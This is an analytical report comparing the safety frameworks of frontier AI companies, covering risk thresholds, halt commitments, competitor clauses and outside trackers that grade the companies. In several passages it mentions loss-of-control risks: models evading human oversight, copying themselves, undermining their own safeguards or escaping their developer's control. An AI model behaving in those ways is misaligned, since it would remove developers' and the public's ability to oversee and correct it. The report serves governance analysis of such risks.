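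The fullest definition is the threshold for new weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "a small number" might mean hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Experts could still disagree about whether a particular model meets this definition, but it is specific enough for them to identify the point of disagreement.

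Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how large it is. But the quoted threshold does not quantify "severe scale".

### From a definition to a decision

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, a model crossed one threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic training make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has described in some detail how it applied this threshold. It first had to judge how much help was significant, because nobody had defined this.

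Anthropic then had to choose tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, METR lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. None of them measured weapon-building directly, so Anthropic's experts had to decide what the scores implied.

In its February 2026 account, Anthropic writes that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

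Anthropic chose to act as if its models might have crossed the threshold, and it applied stricter safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025. Its policy supported this choice. Since a revision in October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so doubt was a reason to apply stricter safeguards. In the same revision, however, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, on the grounds that fixed tests can miss new risks or prove too strict. Outsiders could no longer check results against a list of tests in the policy. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

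Other companies have made similar decisions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. In practice, then, companies have acted when they could not rule out the danger, which is a more cautious threshold than the one in their written definitions. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because a company can always report that it has ruled the danger out.

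### Cyberattack, automated research and loss of control

The frameworks differ more on the other dangers. This table shows which ones each company's thresholds cover, using the same versions as before.

| Company | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, as "AI self-improvement" | No threshold; a research area |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
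| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, under "advanced autonomy" | Partly, under "advanced autonomy" |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Discussed, but no threshold | No | Yes, through the honesty score |
| G42 | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", has one of the more concrete definitions in any framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model crosses it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction alone.

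On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached it. Anthropic's biological tests remained ambiguous for much longer. One likely reason is that a developer can let a model attack an isolated computer system, whereas nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. Evidence about cyberattacks can therefore be much more direct, although words such as "many" still leave room for judgement.

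A number can also help define an intolerable risk. Google's 2025 test for cyber risk was whether a model could help attackers enough to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's "early warning alert threshold", which is meant to be triggered before a model becomes that useful to attackers.

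Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the 2025 version. Anthropic explains the omission only in general terms, saying that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it puts first. The gap is significant because OpenAI's model crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold less than two months after Anthropic's policy took effect. xAI also has no cyber threshold, but it gives a reason. Outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse criminal requests.

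Anthropic's policy is the most specific on automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, the accelerated year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The acceleration counts only if it is plausible that automation caused much of it and likely that progress would accelerate further.

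Anthropic has revised even this definition twice since February 2026 and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarifies that the second test is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, however much they contribute. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

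Loss of control is the risk that the frameworks most often leave out, even though ministers in Seoul named evading human oversight as an example of a severe risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy, self-copying and models that undermine their own safeguards as research areas, for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. It also puts nuclear and radiological risks in this group, and moves persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. xAI calls the exact scenarios for loss of control speculative, and measures honesty because deception could make them worse.

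The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that frameworks concentrate on large-scale risks to public safety and national security. That is a fair reason to keep the list of risks short and leave out ordinary harms such as buggy code, but it does not explain why Meta, Amazon and G42 had no threshold for loss of control.

### How large a catastrophe, and how likely

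A few companies define the size of the harm they have in mind.

| Company and date | Size of harm | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | A "meaningful" increase in risk |
| xAI, December 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
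| Anthropic, July 2026 (new weapons only) | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse | "Potential" for such harm |

xAI took its current definition from California's law on frontier AI. An earlier version of its framework, also from 2025, used a hundred deaths or $1 billion. Although OpenAI has to meet the same law, it does so in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, notes that the company's main framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

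xAI's figures are far lower than OpenAI's, but this does not make xAI the more cautious company. The figures determine which disasters each company is concerned with. They do not determine how much risk of such a disaster it will accept.

A size of harm sets a limit on risk only if the company also gives a probability, or at least a rule for deciding which probabilities are too high. For an attack that would kill 5,000 people, a model that raised the yearly chance by one in a million would add 0.005 expected deaths a year, while a model that raised it by one in ten would add 500. Both models create some risk of severe harm in OpenAI's sense, but most people would tolerate the first and reject the second.

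The companies' capability thresholds do not specify how much risk is intolerable. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its framework gives no figure for how much is sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", also without a number. The July 2026 version is even further from setting a limit. Its thresholds now trigger measures that Anthropic plans to take, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone.

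### The argument about numbers

The companies argue that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to use them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, their systems may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how attackers and the rest of society respond. Deciding how much risk is acceptable also requires weighing harms against benefits, and the Forum thinks people other than the developers should be involved in that. Microsoft similarly argues that its qualitative levels offer flexibility while assessment methods are still developing.

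Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, take the opposite view. They argue that current frameworks lack the rigour of other high-risk industries, and they propose quantitative metrics and clearly defined thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, makes a harsher comparison with nuclear power. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that nobody may legally run a nuclear plant without a deep understanding of how it works and several layers of protection. On this view, companies that cannot estimate a risk should be more cautious, and should not use the uncertainty as an excuse for a vaguer limit.

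Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, which seems the most convincing. They agree that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But they recommend that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then work out which abilities and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. The risk estimate would inform the decision without settling it. In 2024, they found no company that appeared to have a clear limit on acceptable risk, and it was unclear to them whether the existing capability thresholds kept risk acceptable.

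The lack of good data is therefore a strong argument against basing a release decision on a single number, but a weak one against publishing any number. A company could state that it aims to keep the added yearly chance of a pandemic from its models below some figure, admit that its estimate is rough, and explain how that aim shaped its capability thresholds. Readers could then debate the aim and the estimate separately.

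### Reasons, examples and outside advice

Paragraph II also asks for reasons, specific examples and input from trusted outsiders such as home governments.

Official advice on how to do this came late. The UK AI Safety Institute published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit. The paper summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain, in three parts: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. Because frameworks were so new, the institute offered it as an overview and a starting point for discussion. Companies finishing their documents that week had little time to use it, though they already had the British guide of 2023.

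The companies did best at giving examples of intolerable risks. Meta names specific scenarios, such as a well-resourced, skilled group scaling up production of a dangerous biological agent. OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 also describe who a model would help and with what. Explanations of how the companies set their thresholds vary more in quality. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. xAI explains which steps towards a biological weapon it tries to block, but not how it arrived at its scores.

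Evidence of outside influence is limited. xAI names the American standards agency NIST among the organisations that helped it identify those steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. There are good reasons to keep such a list from the public, and officials who have seen it can judge the threshold better than anyone else outside the company, but that doesn't mean they helped set it.

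Companies that set their own thresholds have a conflict of interest. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, warns that they may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below their thresholds. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. Governments promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds. After the Paris summit, the UK institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which still lists as unresolved how to measure each kind of threshold, how to build agreement, and what should happen when a model crosses one.

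The EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR, now goes further than paragraph II by requiring risk levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached, though developers still set the levels themselves. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no cyber level above "Critical", so it sets no further threshold for a model more dangerous than Astra. OpenAI was already rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

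## Whether the frameworks promise to stop

By December 2025, six of the twelve published frameworks had some provision for halting both the development and the deployment of a model that was too dangerous. They were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count comes from comparing two lists in METR's survey, which found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI are only on the first list, Magic and Nvidia only on the second, and Cohere on neither. The halt clause in paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, so at most six of the twenty signatories had a matching promise.

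Even six is a lenient count, because METR included wording of very different strength. Google DeepMind is on both lists, although by then its framework did not mention pausing development.

### How firm each promise was

The table sorts the frameworks by what each company said it would do if its safeguards fell short. It leaves out competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards because of what rivals do.

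| Company | What it said it would do | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "pause development and deployment" | Duty to halt |
| Anthropic | "pause training"; "de-deploy the model" | Duty to halt |
| G42 | Development "must be paused"; deployment "must be restricted" | Duty to halt development, weaker on deployment |
| Amazon | "will not deploy the model" | Duty to halt, for deployment only |
| Meta | "stop development" | Duty with conditions |
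| OpenAI | "halt further development" | Duty with conditions |
| Magic | "halt further model development" | Duty with conditions, for development only |
| Google DeepMind | Release a model only after an internal body approves its safeguards | Duty with conditions for release, none stated for development |
| Naver | "should only deploy" systems with proven safeguards | Closer to an option than a duty |
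| xAI | Keep two test scores within limits | Option, since xAI may deploy if benefits outweigh the risk |
| Nvidia | Have "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Option |
| Cohere | Nothing | Silence |

Microsoft made the plainest promise. It says that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause until mitigation practices improve enough to address that risk. Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, but the promise has no other conditions.

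Anthropic gave the most detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, set out what would happen if a model needed the company's level 3 safeguards and they were not ready:

1. Anthropic's leaders could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network.
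2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would not train an equally capable or more capable model until the level 3 security standard was in place.

Anthropic expected to rarely need the second step. It also promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training, which makes its promise to pause more credible.

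Meta's promise to stop development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would first pause development to investigate whether other barriers would keep the scenario from leading to a real catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to its framework and reassess the model. Development would stay stopped only if it found none, and only until Meta had identified adequate mitigations.

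In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to halting further development at the "Critical" level until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this would let development resume once OpenAI had written the standard down, without having to meet it. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the stricter reading is better, but the table of thresholds does not make this clear. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI promises only to hold back deployment.

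Google DeepMind's wording became weaker during 2025. The February version, which Google DeepMind (2025) published just before the Paris summit, said that a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the September version, omits that sentence. It lists the conditions under which Google will consider a risk acceptable, but leaves readers to infer what happens if a model does not meet them.

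If Magic's models exceed certain benchmark scores before the company has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, its framework commits it to halt development until the tests are ready. Most companies promise to stop only after finding a danger, so a company with poor tests might never have to stop.

### Training, internal use, release and withdrawal

A company can stop in four ways. Pausing training limits how dangerous a model becomes and how much thieves could gain by stealing it. Restricting internal use guards against misbehavior by the model and misuse by employees. Withholding a model from release guards against misuse by outsiders, and withdrawing a released model addresses dangers that the company discovers only after release.

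The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered these stages unevenly.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause until the security standard is in place | Halt at Critical | Security measures expected, but no stated halt |
| Internal use | Deployment standards also cover employees | Safeguards required before large-scale use of a model with High cyber ability | Approval required before large-scale use, for the automated research thresholds |
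| Release | Restrict until safeguards are ready | Hold back at High until safeguards are sufficient | Hold back until an internal body approves |
| Withdrawal | Replace with a less capable model | Review safeguards that seem to be failing | Update safeguards if necessary |

Anthropic considered meeting its security standard enough to resume training, even if its safeguards against misuse were not ready. Google DeepMind similarly says it requires deployment safeguards for release but not for further development. This has some logic, because the public cannot misuse a model it cannot access. But both companies could keep making a model more capable without having a safe way to release it.

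Of the three, only Anthropic promised to withdraw a model after releasing it. Such a promise would not help once a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Meta has released many models this way, so it has to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous. It promised not to release a model that reaches its "high" threshold, one level below the point at which it would stop development.

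### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or their designee makes the final decisions, including on "accepting any residual risks". The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms, so the group is in a weak position to resist a launch the chief executive wants.

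The board is a stronger check. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead with a model that needed level 3 safeguards, they had to share their decision and the supporting report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy did not give the board or the trust a vote on individual models, although the board had to approve any change to the policy. Where the policy's wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive. Staff could report breaches anonymously.

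Google DeepMind's framework is less clear about who decides. The February 2025 version named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, but the September version mentions only "the appropriate governance function".

None of the three frameworks lets anyone outside the company order a halt. Anthropic did promise to notify the American government if a model needed more than its basic level of protection, and Google DeepMind aims to inform authorities about serious unmitigated risks. Officials who receive such a notice may be able to pressure the company.

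### Discretionary language and limits on cost

A company can also avoid a halt by interpreting its framework generously. Google DeepMind's conditions for an acceptable risk begin "if, for example", so the list is open-ended. A risk can count as acceptable if Google has applied the recommended level of security, judges some other level adequate, or decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It would be hard to show that Google had broken such a rule.

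OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is similarly open to interpretation. In the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but says these examples are not a definitive checklist.

Some limits concern cost. For a model at its critical threshold, Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts and to protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That qualifier applies to security, not to the decision to stop, but it still weakens the promise, because halting development does little good if someone steals the model and continues without Meta's safeguards. Paragraph III of the Commitments mentions "robust security controls"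 without allowing for commercial practicability.

Google DeepMind also weighs the burden on innovation when it recommends security levels. It recommends a fairly low level for its main cyber threshold, partly because it considers the burden of a higher one "likely not warranted". Anthropic gave commercial concerns a narrower role. It would choose the interim safeguards that least disturbed its customers, but only from those that met its safety criteria.

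### Competitor clauses

Four of the largest developers let their rivals' conduct affect their own limits in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had explicit clauses, while Google DeepMind and Meta used wording that could have the same effect.

| Company | What a rival has to do | Must the company tell the public? | Must it stay stricter than the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Yes | Yes |
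| Anthropic | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Have a similarly capable public model with few safeguards | No | No |
| Meta | Have a model that gives the same help (on one reading) | No | No |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Besides meeting the two in the table, OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But these conditions don't apply when the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and whenever it does so, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally adjusting anything or announcing a change.

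Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to the section on policy changes. The clause allowed it to lower its required safeguards on the grounds that its own model would add little to a danger a rival had already created. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could lower its safeguards before the rival had passed the threshold, and it did not promise to remain more careful than the rival. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate appendix on competitors.

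Google DeepMind takes rivals into account in its ordinary risk assessment. According to its framework, releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google may also consider its security adequate if it matches other companies' security for similar models.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, questioned the phrase "uniquely enable" in Meta's framework. It asked whether a model would still count if a rival's model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help. If not, one careless competitor could remove Meta's duty to stop. Meta has since changed the wording to "substantially contribute", which mostly solves this problem, but it also removed "stop development" from the same passage.

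### How two standards can fall in turn

Suppose companies A and B both promise to release a model only if its safeguards let through no more than 1 in 100 dangerous requests. Both also have a competitor clause that allows a release if it adds little risk beyond what existing models create. Each company considers letting through one more dangerous request in 100 to be little added risk.

B then releases a model that turns out to let through 5 in 100. A cannot meet its own limit with its next model, but it can cite B's model and release one that lets through 6. B then cites A's model and releases one that lets through 7. Each new model lets through only one more request in 100 than the last, but after each company has used its clause five times, the latest model lets through 15 in 100, fifteen times the original limit.

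OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival would prevent this. With B at 5, A could relax only to 4, and B could not then cite A as a reason to relax further. If both companies had this rule and measured safeguards in the same way, the decline would end after one step. But A's limit would still have risen from 1 to 4, and if B relaxed further for its own reasons, A could relax again as long as it stayed stricter than B. In practice, companies test their safeguards differently, so each could sincerely believe it was the stricter one.

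The example assumes that the companies look only at the latest step. A company that compared each release with the situation before B's first mistake would see the total increase. The frameworks' competitor clauses do not set such a starting point, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed comparisons in some of their capability thresholds.

### The argument about pausing alone

Defenders of competitor clauses argue that a company that pauses alone loses its lead to less careful developers and protects nobody, because a terrorist it turns away can use another company's model. They add that the careful company also loses customers, researchers and influence over how the industry behaves. Google DeepMind makes the related argument in its framework that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless every relevant developer adopts them.

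When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also argued that although it had been able to apply its level 3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights. RAND found that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

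Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hardest, which is when a rival is pressing ahead. A promise that holds only while competitors behave well gives the public little assurance. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company announced it, and included comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. A pause by one company might also do some good by showing governments that a leading developer considered the danger real. Anthropic had once hoped to use its thresholds this way, to press other companies and governments to act.

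The defenders' argument is strongest for misuse, and only when the rival's model is at least as capable and as easy to obtain. It is much weaker if the company's own model is the most capable in the world, because attackers then have no equivalent elsewhere. It is also weak for loss of control, because a model that might escape its developer's oversight adds danger however many other such models exist. Google DeepMind seems to accept part of this. Its framework includes rivals' models among the factors for assessing safeguards against misuse, but not in the corresponding list for automated research.

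### What paragraph IV allows

The critics are largely right about the wording. In AGORA's copy of the Commitments, the halt depends on whether mitigations can keep risks below the thresholds, not on what rivals do. Companies are committed to halting whenever that condition is met. The halt clause begins "In the extreme", which the UK government's press release expanded to "in the most extreme circumstances", but this describes how rarely companies expected to need the clause.

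Anthropic's practical argument also conflicts with this wording. If a company cannot secure a model well enough without a government's help, it cannot apply the mitigations the model needs. Paragraph IV covers that situation and commits the company to stop.

The defenders' best reply is that the footnote on thresholds lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors". A company could therefore define intolerable risk from the start by how much danger its model adds to what is already available. A rival's release would then reduce that added danger, and the company could go ahead without crossing its threshold.

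This reply works better for Google DeepMind and Meta, which built the comparison into their assessments, than for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose clauses let them lower the required safeguards after setting the threshold. This is awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic promised more openness about any such change. The reply is also limited because the Commitments call for thresholds that people can test, and people can hardly test a threshold that changes whenever another company releases a model.

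OpenAI and Anthropic could also cite the clause about evolving approaches, under which they need only give their reasons publicly. That clause would allow a company to adopt a new threshold or a different kind of safeguard. But if a company kept its old threshold, admitted that a model's risk exceeded it, and released the model anyway because a rival had done the same, it would breach paragraph IV even if it explained why.

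## How registers and report cards judged the companies

Few people will compare twelve frameworks line by line, so most outsiders rely on trackers for a quick judgement. METR lists the published frameworks and compares their contents without grading them. The Midas Project graded the first sixteen signatories at the Paris deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), cover companies' safety work more broadly, including their frameworks.

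| Tracker | Who runs it | Companies covered | Evidence used | Form of the result | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and *Common Elements* | METR | The twelve with frameworks | The frameworks themselves | Lists of shared elements | Survey December 2025; register 2026 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | The first sixteen signatories | Frameworks, plus any evidence that companies follow them | Letter grades | February 2025 |
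| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with seven outside experts | Nine, of which seven are signatories | Public documents, news reports, test results and a company survey | Letter grades | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman, alone | Seven, of which six are signatories | Public information | Percentages | Not maintained since September 2025 |

### Listing frameworks without grading them

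METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the March 2025 edition added nine. METR looks for nine elements in each framework and quotes the relevant passages. Besides thresholds and the two kinds of halt, the elements are security for model weights, deployment safeguards, thorough testing, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a process for updating the policy.

METR does not add up the results by company. Doing so with the December 2025 lists gives the following totals.

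| Elements present, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, Nvidia |
| 4 | Cohere |

These totals measure how complete a framework is, not how good it is. G42 gets the same total as Anthropic, although G42's thresholds cover only biological threats and cyberattacks. All twelve frameworks have some provision for accountability and for updates, so those two elements do not distinguish the companies.

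The rarest element, found in only seven frameworks, is a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing so that the tests do not underestimate them. METR found no such plan in the frameworks of Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Without one, a company can easily miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. It also has a stake in the approach, since it helped develop the idea of these policies, has written sample frameworks and offers to advise companies writing their own. That stake matters little for the register, because anyone can check its entries against the documents. The current register, METR's *Published company policies*, also keeps old versions, which makes it much easier to check what a company has changed. It has nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

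### Grades for the Seoul promise

While most signatories were still writing their frameworks, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade them. Their rubric has seven criteria, which fall under three questions:

- **Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?** Graders look at how credible the framework is and how well it allows for uncertainty.
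- **Will the company follow it?** The criteria are how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough power.
- **Can outsiders confirm both?** This depends on transparency and on scrutiny by third parties.

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. An A means there is only marginal room for improvement. The rubric's sample results give each framework seven separate grades and no overall grade, so a reader could see that a framework was transparent but weak.

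Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to use the rubric. Independent researchers could fill in a survey. They could also hold a workshop to discuss their reasons and then revise their grades, a method known as a Delphi study. Or an auditor could grade the framework after seeing confidential information and interviewing key staff. Without that kind of access, it is hard to judge whether a company will follow its framework. They also acknowledged that many of the criteria are difficult to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, and that the rubric weights all seven criteria equally though they probably differ in importance.

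The Midas Project's tracker came out at the Paris deadline and is the only one of the four designed to grade the Seoul promise itself. The group, founded in early 2024, relies on donations and mostly unpaid volunteers. It assessed each company on five components of the promise. The tracker's maker advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, describing them as one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented.

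Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Six companies got an F, according to the announcement in the Journal of Cyber Policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists four companies as having partly complied and six as having fallen short, so ten of the sixteen had not met every component.

The announcement does not name the six companies that received an F. They were probably the six that had no framework focused on severe risks when the Paris summit closed: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The number matches, and a company without one could hardly have met the central component. If so, Meta and xAI, which were also among the ten, had partly complied.

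The other six companies had met every component, but none earned more than a B-. The Midas Project also found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so it seems to have credited companies for having thresholds and then marked them down for quality. This is a reasonable way to grade, but "fully met" is a generous description, because Paragraph II asks for thresholds that people can test, and a vague threshold does not clearly satisfy it.

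The Midas Project planned to keep the tracker up to date. It has more recently worked on a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

### Grades for wider safety conduct

The Future of Life Institute published the first AI Safety Index in 2024. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes coverage in IEEE Spectrum, gives the main results: Anthropic got a C, the other five companies got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed. The July 2026 Index is the fourth edition. The institute produced the grades as follows:

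1. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions.
2. Seven outside experts, who volunteered their time, received the evidence. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who had called for shared thresholds at the time of the Seoul summit.
3. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew well. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.
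4. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

The table shows the grades most relevant to the Commitments. "Existential safety" is the institute's term for how well a company is preparing for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Signatory | Framework published | Grade for frameworks | Grade for existential safety | Overall grade (score) |
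|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | D | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | F | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F (0.33) |

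The experts considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it with outside review of the company's risk reports. They praised Meta's analysis of how harm could occur but found its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Their main complaints about the published frameworks were vague thresholds and weak oversight. One expert argued that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by retreating from its promise to pause. The evidence predates Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold.

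The grades for existential safety are lower. The highest is a D+, and a company can get it without having a plan, because strategy is only one of four indicators. The others are internal monitoring and control, the company's own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The experts found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but placed them above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The highest grade in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), was a D.

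AI Lab Watch scored planning separately. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to plan for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and that safety proves difficult. In a July 2025 copy of the site, Google DeepMind has 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have zero. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic has 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%.

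These percentages are low partly because Stein-Perlman measured companies against what he thought they should do, which was far more than they had promised. For example, he wanted them to prepare to protect their weights from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. No company scored above 5% on that.

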